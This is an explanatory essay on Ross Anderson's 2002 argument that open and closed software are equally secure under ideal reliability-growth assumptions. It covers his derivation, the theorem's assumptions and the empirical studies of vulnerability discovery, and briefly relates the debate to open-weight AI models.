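# Ross Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally, and its bearing on open-weight AI models

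## The dispute over open source and what Anderson claimed

Ross Anderson (1956–2024) was a British security engineer at the University of Cambridge. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), he argued that opening a computer system to inspection helps attackers and defenders equally, provided the system behaves as the standard theory of software reliability assumes. He wrote the paper for a conference on the economics of open-source software. By then, the question of whether published code is safer than secret code had reached an American court.

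Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A compiler translates this text into object code, the instructions the machine runs, which people can read only slowly and with special tools. Open-source projects publish their source code and let anyone change and redistribute it. The usual examples in 2002 were the operating system GNU/Linux and the web server Apache. A proprietary vendor such as Microsoft normally ships the object code and keeps the source code private.

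Every large program contains bugs, and some are vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use, for instance, to read private files or take over the machine. The vendor or the project's volunteers fix a vulnerability by issuing a patch, a change to the software that protects a machine only once somebody installs it. Readable source code can help both defenders, who can report a flaw they find and get it patched, and attackers, who can use the same flaw to break in.

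### The two sides in 2002

Open-source advocates had a slogan from the programmer Eric Raymond, whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* dates from 1998. Anderson quotes it as "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow," meaning that if enough people read the code, every flaw will be obvious to someone, who can then fix it. In a remark in *Open source security*, Vincent Rijmen, a designer of the cipher that became the US government's encryption standard, argued that publication helps more by forcing programmers to write clearer code, which is easier to check. Elias Levy, a former moderator of the security mailing list Bugtraq, was less sure, and titled an article "Is Open Source Really More Secure than Closed?"

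Cryptographers had an older argument, from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who in 1883 advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy already knows how the cipher works. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should have to stay hidden. Kerckhoffs's principle differs from Raymond's claim, since a designer can follow it without publishing anything. But generations of cryptographers had learned from it to distrust any system whose safety depended on keeping its design secret.

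Opponents of open source pointed out that attackers can read the source code too. In a 2002 white paper, the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution, an American think tank, warned that potential hackers "have also had the opportunity to study the software closely". Jim Allchin, Microsoft's senior vice president for Windows, made a similar argument in court that May, testifying that the more virus writers know about the antivirus mechanisms in Windows, the easier it becomes to write viruses or disable those mechanisms. The news story *Open, closed source security about equal?* (2002) reported his testimony alongside Anderson's paper.

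The dispute had financial consequences because Microsoft's antitrust settlement with the US Department of Justice required the company to show competitors how its interfaces worked, but let it withhold anything whose disclosure might harm security. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), the book chapter that grew out of the 2002 paper, Anderson remarked that Microsoft was now discovering that many more parts of its systems affected security than anyone had thought.

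Counting flaws did not settle the matter. In November 2002 the Aberdeen Group, a research firm, declared that open-source software had replaced Microsoft as the "poster child" for security problems. Of the 29 advisories that CERT, a body that publishes security warnings, had issued in the first ten months of the year, 16 concerned open-source or Linux software and seven concerned Microsoft's. In *Is Open-Source Software Less Secure?* (2002), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one reader thought that these figures favoured open source, because there was at least twice as much of it as of Microsoft software, perhaps ten times as much, and because the count did not reflect how severe each flaw was. Anderson had already written in his June paper that the question ought to have a clear answer, based on accepted models of software reliability, data on reported vulnerabilities or, preferably,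 both.

### A talk about something else

Anderson came to the subject through banking. In *Professor Ross Anderson Full Interview Transcript* (2024), he told Archives of IT that he had studied mathematics at Cambridge, looked after cash machine security at Barclays, and later served as an expert witness for 2,000 people who were suing thirteen banks over phantom withdrawals. The procedures around the machines' cryptography had failed, though the cryptography itself was mostly sound. By 2001 he was explaining such failures through incentives, and in 2002 he and the economist Hal Varian held the first workshop on the economics of information security.

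The organisers of the Toulouse conference, held on 20 and 21 June 2002, had invited Anderson to give an opening talk on a different topic, an industry plan known as TCPA. He explains in his acknowledgements that he had discovered the reliability result "the previous week" and found it "just too appropriate not to include". Mike Roe, who commented on the paper, thought it could be split into two, and Anderson accepted that this might be fair. Anderson had worked out the underlying mathematics with Robert Brady and R. C. Ball in a 1999 technical report on why software becomes reliable so slowly. In 2002 he extended the argument from reliability to the dispute over openness.

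TCPA stood for the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had formed in 1999. The alliance planned to put a component in PCs that would check what hardware and software a machine was running and certify the result to outsiders. Anderson argued that film studios and software companies could use it to control remotely which programs could open which files, and so lock out competitors. The plan's backers advertised it as security for users, but he expected it to entrench the dominant vendors and thought it might threaten the existence of open systems.

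The first name in the paper's subtitle, *The Dance of Boltzmann, Coase and Moore*, is that of Ludwig Boltzmann, a founder of statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles. The proof in the appendix borrows the method of statistical mechanics, including a "temperature" and an "entropy" for bugs. Ronald Coase was an economist known for his work on transaction costs, the costs of making and carrying out a deal. Anderson lists such costs among the things that can upset his result, and he cites "Coase's Penguin", an essay by Yochai Benkler on how volunteers come to produce Linux. Anderson never explains "Moore", but a reasonable guess is Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel, the company leading TCPA.

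### The equivalence result

Anderson began by defining open and closed systems broadly, as differing only in how difficult it is to find a vulnerability in them. In the later chapter, the difference is in the difficulty of "finding and fixing" one. Openness in this sense comes in degrees and applies to more than source code. Anyone with debugging tools can inspect object code to some extent, though patching it may be hard. Engineers can often reverse engineer a supposedly tamper-proof chip with surprisingly little effort.

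A law can also close a system by forbidding people to report its defects. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against any reporting of cash-machine vulnerabilities that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The researchers had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and readers downloaded the technical report over 110,000 times.

Anderson argued that if a system is large and complex enough for statistics to apply, openness helps attack and defence equally in the long run, so it makes no difference to security whether the system is open or closed. Secrecy slows both sides. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw five times harder to find. An attacker then needs five times as long to find any particular flaw. But the earlier testers were also only a fifth as effective, so they left more flaws in place, including easier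 ones, and the attacker's chance of finding some flaw is unchanged.

Anderson argued that a company gains only a brief advantage when its own staff can read the source and attackers cannot. He reasoned that a product's outside testers, who also lack the source, may number tens of thousands against a few dozen insiders, so their work soon outweighs any head start the insiders gave it.

Openness can help attackers and defenders equally and still leave one side with better odds. Anderson thought that a system with a large number of rare flaws favours the attacker whether it is open or closed. The attacker needs only one flaw, and a defender can search for years and still not find that flaw before the attacker uses it.

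### "Equally secure"

The first reports divided the paper much as Roe had suggested. Markoff's *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced* (2002), published in the New York Times on the day of the talk, led with the attack on TCPA. The ZDNet story that quoted Allchin focused on the other half and concluded that Anderson had given both sides useful arguments while undermining each. On the programmers' forum Slashdot, the post *Security of Open vs. Closed Source Software* summarized the result as "equally secure" and drew 366 comments.

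Techdirt, in *Ideally, Open And Closed Source Programs Are Equally As Secure* (2002), found the study slightly more scientific than the Tocqueville paper but complained that it dealt with "a very theoretical world". One of the site's readers objected that the result was "a long way from saying IIS is as secure as Apache", IIS being Microsoft's web server. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* (2012) that Craig Mundie, Microsoft's number three, flew out in a private plane to debate the issue.

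A Linux user group in London gave Anderson a friendlier hearing. According to The Register's *Open and closed security are roughly equivalent*, people in the audience said that vulnerabilities often turn up in the "boring bits" of an operating system, perhaps because managers leave those to the least competent programmers. Anderson repeats the point in his chapter, where he thanks that audience. He also told The Register that he was only fleshing out what people in the security industry knew from common sense. That was too modest, because many of them had common-sense reasons for believing the opposite.

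### What he did not claim

The phrase "equally secure" leaves out the theorem's conditions, which Anderson restated in the chapter. He wrote that the theorem had caused "consternation in some circles" because people took it to mean that open systems are in general no better than closed ones. He had already warned against this reading in Toulouse, where he denied that proprietary and open-source software must be evenly matched in any given situation. But the Toulouse paper also raised the question of whether openness favours attack or defence and said, "This paper answers that question." In the chapter he claimed only "a partial answer", and the new title includes a disclaimer in brackets.

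To show what kind of theorem he had in mind, Anderson turned to auctions. A government with a licence to sell can choose among several formats:

- In a sealed-bid auction everyone submits an envelope, and the highest bid wins.
- In an English auction the price rises until one bidder remains, who pays about what the runner-up was willing to pay.
- In an all-pay auction every bidder has to pay the current price at each round, and the losers get no refund. Anderson likens this to litigation.

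By the revenue equivalence theorem, all well-behaved auctions, including these formats, raise the same amount on average under ideal conditions, because bidders adapt to the rules. For example, someone who must pay the full amount of a sealed bid will bid less than the licence is worth to them.

Then governments auctioned radio spectrum for third-generation mobile phones, and very small differences in the rules led to huge differences in the proceeds. Britain and Denmark raised enormous sums, while the Dutch and the Austrians, in Anderson's words, "got peanuts". This did not refute the theorem, because the real auctions did not meet its conditions. Economists could check those conditions one at a time to see what had gone wrong. The theorem assumes, for instance, that a bidder is indifferent between a certain profit of $1 billion and an even chance of $2 billion. But an established phone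 company that feared it would not survive losing might pay more in a sealed-bid auction. Some bidders also signalled their intentions to one another through their bids, and some incumbents scared new entrants away.

Anderson wanted people to use his theorem in the same way. Anyone who prefers an open or closed system in a particular case has to identify a way that system departs from the ideal. One such departure carries over almost directly from auctions to software. Correlation between bidders' private information can make one auction format more lucrative than another, and similar vulnerabilities can likewise favour attack or defence. He expected attackers to look for such departures, much as the phone companies had hired economists to find ways of gaming the spectrum auctions.

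This reading makes the theorem easier to defend but limits its use. No real system meets the conditions exactly, so no one can decide whether to publish from the theorem alone. Anderson accepted this limit when he called for data on which departures from the conditions matter most, and he suggested studying programs that had split into an open version and a closed one.

### Open-weight models

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that its developer sets by training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and other people can use it only through the developer's service. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Can open weight models ever be safe*, describes open-weight models as not fully open-source, and a developer can publish the weights while withholding the training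 data and code. People are asking Anderson's question again about these models for two reasons. Developers must decide which models to release, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for doing so. People also still argue from the record of open-source software, a comparison that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig dismisses in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*.

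## How the result is derived and what it assumes

Anderson built his result on an older finding about how slowly large programs become reliable. In 1984 E. N. Adams published a study of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. From this and later work, safety engineers drew the rule of thumb that a large system needs at least 10,000 hours of testing if it must run for 10,000 hours between failures. The testing needed grows in proportion to the reliability required, so certifying aircraft controls to a target of one failure in a billion hours calls for something like a billion hours of tests.

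Adams had unusually good data because IBM charged customers by machine usage and so knew how long its software had run. Most fault records don't include running time, as Jones (2020) complained in *What do we know about software reliability?*, which calls Adams's data set "tiny" but one of the few that are public.

The rule puzzled theorists because the chance that a single flaw remains falls exponentially with testing, if every test is equally likely to expose it. In *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball set out to explain why a large system with many such flaws improves much more slowly.

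### One flaw, then many

Let ε, the findability of a flaw, be the chance that one random test triggers it. The flaw escapes a single test with probability 1 − ε. It escapes t tests with probability (1 − ε)^t, which for small ε is very close to e^(−εt), where e is the constant 2.718. A flaw can cause trouble only if it is still there, so after t tests it adds to the system's failure rate an average of

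ε · e^(−εt)

After 10,000 tests, a flaw that one test in 100 would trigger is almost certainly gone, while one that a single test in a million would trigger is almost certainly still there but adds only about one failure per million tests. The flaw that adds the most to the failure rate, on average, is one that one test in 10,000 would trigger. It has a 37% chance of surviving, and its average contribution is about 37 times that of the one-in-a-million flaw.

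Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, turned this into a general limit. They explain the reasoning most clearly in a later paper, *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002). Differentiating the expression above shows that it peaks at ε = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t). No flaw can add more than that on average, so for a system that started with N flaws,

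E ≤ N/(e·t)

where E is the failure rate, the chance that the next test triggers a remaining flaw. The limit holds whatever the findability of each flaw, and an engineer who can estimate N can work it out before the product ships. For example, a program that starts with 100 flaws and gets 10,000 hours of testing and repair should then run for at least 272 hours between failures. This is an average over many such programs, and an unlucky one can do worse.

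### From "at most" to "about"

Anderson needed a rough estimate of the failure rate. An upper limit doesn't provide one, since two systems can both stay within it and still have very different failure rates. Brady, Anderson and Ball had been working on this in 1995 and 1996, and learned of Bishop and Bloomfield's result from a conference referee. The three concluded that a large system's failure rate stays close to a limit of the same form, E ≈ k/t, where k is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code.

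Brady and colleagues reached the result by comparing bugs to the particles of a gas. In a gas at temperature T, the share of particles with energy ε falls off as e^(−ε/T). The survival formula for flaws has the same form if T stands for 1/t and ε for how easy a flaw is to find. Testing a program is then like cooling a gas, and the flaws that are easiest to find, which have the highest energy, disappear first. Physicists can predict how a gas behaves without following each particle, and Brady and colleagues wanted to do the same for a program without knowing its individual bugs.

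The "at most" part of their argument also holds without the physics. If programmers repair every flaw that causes a failure, the number of flaws removed equals the sum of the failure rates over all the tests. The failure rate only falls, so the rate in every earlier test was at least as high as the current rate, E. After t tests, programmers have therefore removed at least E·t flaws. They cannot have removed more than the program began with, so E·t can never exceed the initial number of flaws.

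Brady and colleagues turn the upper bound E ≤ k/t into an approximation by writing E·t as its maximum, k, minus a shortfall that may change with t. The shortfall can never exceed k, so it cannot grow indefinitely. If it shrinks quickly, it soon becomes negligible. If it changes very slowly, they treat it as constant and absorb it into k. This gives E ≈ k/t for any t much larger than the initial number of flaws and much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

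This step does not rule out the possibility that the constant part of the shortfall equals k, in which case the failure rate falls faster than 1/t. For example, a program with equal numbers of flaws at every findability up to some maximum would have a failure rate proportional to 1/t². Brady and colleagues argue that testing has already removed those flaws from any well-tested program. E ≈ k/t therefore depends on their empirical claim that, in large programs, the density of flaws at findability ε is about k/ε.

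A density of k/ε means that each tenfold band of findability contains the same number of flaws, about 2.3k. There are as many flaws that one test in 1,000 to 10,000 would trigger as flaws that one test in 100 to 1,000 would. Multiplying the density by what each flaw contributes and adding up gives

E = ∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = k/t

Each tenfold increase in testing removes roughly one more band of flaws. Each band contains the same number of flaws but takes ten times as much work to remove as the one before, which is why reliability grows so slowly. The rule that it takes 10,000 hours of testing to reach a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours is the case k = 1, and a program with a larger k needs proportionally more testing.

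The main text of the 2002 paper contains a slip. Anderson writes the failure rate as a sum of the terms e^(−εt), but omits the weight ε that should multiply each term. Without the weight, the sum gives the expected number of surviving flaws, which falls much more slowly than 1/t. The 1999 report and the appendix to the 2002 paper both include the weight, so the result stands. The weight matters for the next step because the attacker's difficulty enters through it.

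### Why the difficulty cancels

Now suppose the source code is secret, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. In his 2005 chapter, Anderson cites an estimate by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. Let λd be the factor for the defenders who tested the system and λa the factor for the attackers who now probe it. A factor of 1 means full access to the source.

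The defenders' t tests did only as much good as t/λd tests with the source would have done. Someone with full access would therefore trigger a remaining flaw at a rate of k divided by t/λd, which is λd·k/t. The attackers trigger each flaw λa times less often than that, so for them

E = (λd/λa) · k/t

Anderson did not write out the ratio, but it combines the cases he considered. For example, suppose λ = 5, k = 10 and past testing totals 10,000 hours.

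| Who has the source | λd | λa | Failure rate | Average time for attackers to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 1 | 1 | k/t | 1,000 hours |
| Neither side | 5 | 5 | k/t | 1,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 1 | 5 | k/(5t) | 5,000 hours |

When neither side has the source, the testers have done the equivalent of only 2,000 hours of open testing. An attacker with the source would find a flaw in 200 hours. The actual attackers lack it, so they take five times as long, or 1,000 hours, the same as if the system had been open all along. By the same formula, if outsiders did all the testing and the source then leaks to attackers, the time to find a flaw drops from 1,000 hours to 200.

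Anderson argued that proprietary software would soon lose the strong advantage it appears to have in the row where only the defenders have the source, because the work of the far more numerous outside testers would outweigh that of the insiders. He thought this would hold even with λ as high as 100. Salaried testers also find fewer bugs as time goes on, so each bug costs more to find, and at some point the vendor does better to hand the product over to outsiders, who work unpaid.

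His formulas can be used to check this. If insiders contribute t₁ of testing and outsiders t₂, the attackers face a failure rate of k/(λt₁ + t₂). Suppose that 50 insiders and 20,000 outsiders each test for a year. With λ = 5, the insiders' work counts for 250 outsider-years and lowers the failure rate by about 1%. With λ = 100, it counts for 5,000 and lowers the rate by 20%, so the outsiders' testing does not swamp it. The reply therefore works well for the usual estimates of λ, but less well for very large ones. It would fail for a vendor whose own testing with the source approached the scale of the outsiders' testing.

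### How exact the equivalence is

The difficulty factors cancel exactly only if the density of flaws is k/ε. Anderson did not work out what happens otherwise, but the calculation follows from his formulas. Suppose that the density is proportional to ε^x, for some x above −2. The failure rate after t tests is then proportional to t^−(x+2). Closing the system to both sides cuts the effective testing from t to t/λ, which raises the failure rate by a factor of λ^(x+2). It also makes the remaining flaws λ times harder for attackers to trigger, which divides the rate by λ. Altogether, closing the system multiplies E by

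λ^(x+1)

At x = −1 this equals 1 for every λ, which is Anderson's result. With λ = 4 and x = −1.5 it equals 0.5, so secrecy halves the failure rate. With λ = 4 and x = −0.5 it equals 2, so secrecy doubles the rate. A more negative x means more of the flaws are rare. Testers would have missed most of those even with the source, so secrecy hinders the defenders little while slowing the attackers by the full factor. If easy flaws make up more of the total, secrecy does more harm, because it leaves many flaws in place that open testing would have removed.

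Measured values of x fall in the right region but are not always −1. Brady and colleagues found in Adams's tables a density close to ε^−1.5 for the easier flaws, shifting to ε^−1 for the rarer ones. The flaws that matter most after t tests have a findability near 1/t, so by this reading secrecy helps the defenders of a young system, and the advantage fades as the system matures. This reading depends on a correction to Adams, who took the tables to show the density itself. Brady and colleagues argue that they show the density multiplied by ε. If Adams were right, the exponents would be −0.5 and 0, and openness would help the defenders throughout.

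Controlled experiments give a value near −1. In *Software Reliability*, a Boeing study for NASA, Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984) ran programs on random inputs and compared the output with that of an older program that had long been in use. They fixed each error as it appeared, then restored the original program and started again, 50 times for each program. The logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line with the number of errors fixed. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study that used radar-tracking software, found roughly the same pattern. Each fix therefore cut the failure rate by about the same proportion, as one would expect if the flaws were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which is the spacing given by the density k/ε. However, a single programmer wrote each of the Boeing programs, so they are very different from an operating system.

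Bishop and Bloomfield later came to prefer a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003) starts from work by R. E. Mullen, who had shown that this distribution fits Adams's data better than Adams's own power law. Bishop and Bloomfield suggested that the fit comes from the way programs branch. A program reaches any given piece of code through a series of branches, so the chance of reaching it is the product of the chances at each branch, and products of many random factors tend towards a log-normal distribution. In a program of over 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, they found that the rates at which its pieces of code ran were close to log-normal.

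A log-normal distribution also gives a tighter limit on the failure rate, N/(σ√(2π)·t), where σ measures how widely the findabilities spread. For several IBM and Stratus systems, σ is between about 2.6 and 3.5, so this limit is roughly a third to a half of N/(e·t).

Under the log-normal curve, x changes over a system's life. With σ = 3, x is −1 for a flaw of median findability, −1.5 for one about 90 times easier to find, and −0.5 for one about 90 times harder. Secrecy therefore favours the defenders at first and the attackers later, and the two sides are exactly balanced at only one point in between. With λ = 4, the imbalance stays within roughly a factor of two either way while the amount of testing grows about 8,000-fold. By comparison, having the source when the other side does not would give a fourfold advantage. On this model, Anderson's equivalence is therefore a fair approximation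 for much of a system's life, but it is not exact.

### The assumptions

Anderson lists some of the result's conditions in his chapter, and the others follow from the derivation. The comparison also assumes that code quality, k, and the amount of testing, t, are the same for the open and the closed system.

1. The system has many flaws. With only a few, luck does not average out, and the failure rate can fall exponentially instead of as k/t.

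2. The flaws are independent. Finding or repairing one does not make any other easier or harder to find.

3. Testers and attackers search at random, and over the same range of inputs. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), gives an example of what can happen otherwise. A program has two branches of equal length, and testers send 99% of their runs down one of them. If users then divide their runs evenly, the limit on the failure rate goes up 17-fold.

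4. Defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. If a flaw has to cause d failures before anyone fixes it, Bishop and Bloomfield show that their limit rises by a factor of d. Anderson cites Adams's report that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them, which would make d equal to 8. The delay cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for open and closed systems.

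5. Nobody introduces new flaws, whether through bad repairs or through new features. Brady and colleagues can allow for some bad repairs, for instance by counting each one as only 85% of a flaw removed, without changing the form of the result. New code is a bigger problem because it has had little testing, and Anderson expected it to dominate the failure rate.

6. Secrecy makes the search equally hard for both sides, so that λd = λa.

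7. The system has reached its long-run state. The formula k/t does not describe the period just after something changes. Anderson's example is an academic who publishes a new type of attack. An attacker can quickly read through the Linux source to see whether it applies there, but needs much longer to build the tests that would show whether it works on Windows.

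## What evidence from software shows

### Equal help, unequal strength

Anderson uses an extreme case to show how far a large number of rare flaws can favour the attacker. A system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to trigger on average. Together they cause a failure about once every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a way in. A defender who tests for a million hours finds only about 1,000 of the million flaws, so the chance of having removed the one the attacker will use is about one in a thousand.

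Anderson told an earlier version as a story in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), also with a million flaws. Paddy, who works for the IRA, can spend 1,000 hours a year trying to break into a British Army computer. Brian defends it with ten million hours of testing a year. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 flaws in the first year, which gives him a 10% chance of having found the one Paddy found. Anderson's own figures should give 10,000 flaws and a 1% chance, which makes his point stronger.

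Anderson considered what might help Brian, the defender. If only 1% of the flaws affected security, Paddy, the attacker, would need 100 helpers, but their combined effort would still be far less than Brian's. A new compiler might remove a whole class of flaws at once. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to find every flaw in it, but Anderson doubted that vendors would do this, because it would make work harder for the developers who write applications for their systems.

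The equivalence result does not hold for the million-flaw system. Suppose that secrecy makes each flaw five times harder to find. The attacker now needs 5,000 hours instead of 1,000. The defender's million hours remove one flaw in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000, which hardly matters because almost all the flaws remain either way. Secrecy therefore makes this system about five times safer. Its effects on attacker and defender cancel only if testing removes a large share of the flaws that attackers would otherwise find, so it matters whether testing does this in practice.

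### People who search on purpose

Anderson's model treats attackers as testers who find flaws at random. In *Security and open source*, a reply to Anderson's talk, Roger Needham objected that security bugs differ from ordinary ones for a social reason. If a library gets the square root of 2 wrong, people laugh and use another library, but if a bug opens a way into other people's computers, some people "make it their personal priority to make the wrong behavior happen". Needham, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, thought this must affect any statistical analysis.

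Anderson agreed that hostile testers find more flaws. After Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the system. But he thought that in many cases hostility only changes the value of λ, the factor by which secrecy makes flaws harder to find. Determined attackers are a problem for the equivalence result only if openness helps them direct their search for flaws more than it helps testers direct theirs. One way this could happen, according to Anderson, is that most bugs are in recently added code and attackers can tell from the source which code is new.

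Needham reported that Microsoft had let many more people read its code under its Shared Source programme, yet the reports of security bugs were not coming from them. This did not surprise him, because many such bugs are in dull, out-of-the-way code, and he doubted that even Anderson and his students would spend much time on it unless somebody paid them. An attacker has a reason to read it. If attackers read the source and defenders do not, the situation is the same as when a closed system's source leaks. With λ = 5, attackers find a flaw five times sooner.

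Needham gave no figures, and he was describing his own employer's code. Volunteers may take more care with software they use and can change. Anderson offered a rough calculation that favoured the volunteers. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, but Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If users are testers, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson inferred that Linux made up the difference through better initial code, more effective testing, or both. His calculation relies on reported vulnerabilities as a measure of security, and Needham had warned that they are a weak measure.

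### The period after the source opens

The formula k/t describes a system in a steady state, which publishing the source code disrupts. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, distinguish a system's security, which depends on the number and severity of its vulnerabilities, from its exposure, the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing the source adds no vulnerabilities but makes existing ones easier to see, so exposure rises at first. They argue that it later falls, because users can find and patch flaws without waiting for a vendor, and because programmers take more care when strangers will read their work. They expect the period of higher exposure to be short.

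On Anderson's assumptions, it could be long. In the earlier example, outsiders have tested a system for 10,000 hours without the source, with λ = 5 and k = 10. Opening the system cuts the attackers' average time to find a flaw from 1,000 hours to 200. It then takes another 8,000 hours of open testing to get back to 1,000. If the system had stayed closed, the same 8,000 hours would have raised the figure to 1,800. With more testing, the opened system's figure gets proportionally closer to the closed system's but never exceeds it.

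Hoepman and Jacobs's argument for openness therefore depends on differences that Anderson's ideal case leaves out, such as more testers, better code or faster repair. They cite evidence that open-source projects release patches almost twice as fast, which would nearly halve the time that users are exposed. They also doubt that source code stays secret. Source code for Diebold voting machines turned up on the internet, and researchers found serious vulnerabilities in it. When parts of the Windows NT source became public, somebody published an attack based on it within days. A vendor whose source leaks suffers the same fall from 1,000 hours to 200, but cannot choose the date and has no outside programmers ready to help.

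### Flaws that share a cause

The equivalence result also assumes that finding one flaw does not help anyone find the next. Anderson's counterexample is the cryptographic processor that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Banks had used these devices for about 20 years. Some manuals were available online, but few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective.

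The banks had learned very little from twenty years of use, because hardly anyone had been trying to break the devices. After the first attacks, people knew where to look for more flaws.

Defenders can also benefit when many vulnerabilities share a cause. In a stack overflow, a program writes more data to a region of memory than the region can hold, which can let an attacker take control. Attackers benefited first, because they could write one tool that bombarded many programs with unsuitable inputs. Engineers later developed compiler extensions and code-analysis tools that work against stack overflows as a class. Anderson thought these developments might have tilted the balance towards defenders.

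### Does finding flaws use them up?

Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), asked whether all the work of finding and publishing vulnerabilities was making software any safer. When a well-meaning researcher reports a flaw and the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw too, and they can use it against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But with some probability p an attacker finds the same flaw, uses it privately at a cost of C_priv, and eventually gives it away, after which the public attacks follow anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

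p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones, for example, p has to exceed 80%.

Rescorla estimated p from the rate at which people found vulnerabilities. A falling rate would suggest that the supply was running down and that someone else would probably soon find any given flaw, while a constant rate would suggest a supply so large that two people would rarely find the same one. He looked at two closed systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and two open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, each with 39 to 111 vulnerabilities. None of the trend lines he fitted showed a significant decline.

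Rescorla pooled 1,391 vulnerabilities from many programs, a method he knew would exaggerate any decline in the rate of discovery, and still found that it took between two and a half and three and a half years for half of them to come to light. He argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people would rather suffer the attacks later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosing a flaw would be justified only if private discovery by an attacker would cost 12% more than disclosure. He thought this unlikely, because heavy use of a secret flaw soon gives it away.

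Anderson took these results as support for his model, which predicts slow improvement. But if there were no improvement at all, the equivalence would fail as it does in the million-flaw example. Closed systems would be safer, because searching without the source code would still slow attackers but would not set defenders back.

Rescorla acknowledged that his data were poor. The database often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, and its dates could be wrong by months. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter built a better record for OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced each vulnerability through the project's archive of code changes to find when it entered the code. Over 7.5 years and fifteen versions, they counted 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87, or 62%, were already in the code when the study period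 began.

Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. The decline was slow, since half of the older vulnerabilities that people found had gone undetected for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted the data acceptably. In that model the failure rate is proportional to 1/(t + a), where a is a constant, so it approaches Anderson's k/t when t is large. The fitted rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024, as one would expect if the code had already had six or seven years of similar testing before the study.

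This is the best evidence that finding flaws reduces the number left, at about the pace Anderson assumed. But it comes from one unusually careful project, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching. Reports would also have fallen if people had lost interest in old code.

Anderson expected new code to dominate the failure rate, but in OpenBSD it did not, mainly because so much of the code was old. At least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since the first. Some additions were still much worse than the rest. Code new in version 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code, perhaps because it included security functions that attracted more scrutiny.

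In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment tested Rescorla's p, the probability that a vulnerability will be rediscovered, more directly. Microsoft's security bulletins name the people who reported each vulnerability. Of the 182 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004 with a named finder, at least 14, or one in 13, were found independently by two or three people. That is too many to ignore, but by itself it would justify disclosure under Rescorla's condition only if private attacks did more than 12 times as much damage as public ones. The figure is a minimum, because Ozment could count only rediscoveries that people reported and that happened before Microsoft issued a patch, usually within three months.

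Ozment suggested that people often find the same flaws because they use similar tools or because they all turn to a newly fashionable target. Between August and October 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries. These data support the idea that the number of flaws is finite, but they count against Anderson's assumption that people search for flaws at random.

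### Open and closed products compared

If departures from the ideal generally favoured one side, we would expect open and closed software to differ in security. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared eight open-source and nine closed-source packages, including rival browsers, web servers and operating systems. For 12 of the 17, the number of published vulnerabilities grew roughly in a straight line over time, as Rescorla would have expected. The two web servers had almost the same rate, with a vulnerability published on average every 40.9 days for Microsoft's IIS and every 40.6 days for Apache.

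| Median across packages | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score, out of 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of vulnerabilities that were highly severe | 30.3% | 46.0% |
| Share still without a patch | 17.6% | 30.4% |

The open-source packages look better on each measure, but Schryen found no statistically significant difference in severity. With only 17 packages, his test could easily miss a real difference, and the gap in highly severe vulnerabilities was close to significant (p = 0.06). His results are therefore compatible with Anderson's equivalence but do little to confirm it.

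Schryen concluded that patching depends more on the vendor's policy than on whether the source is open. Patching varied even within Microsoft, which had left 4% of the vulnerabilities in Office 2003 unpatched, but 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei, Blaze and colleagues (2010) also studied open and closed products, from release to the fourth published vulnerability, and found that factors outside the software mattered much more than the software's own properties.

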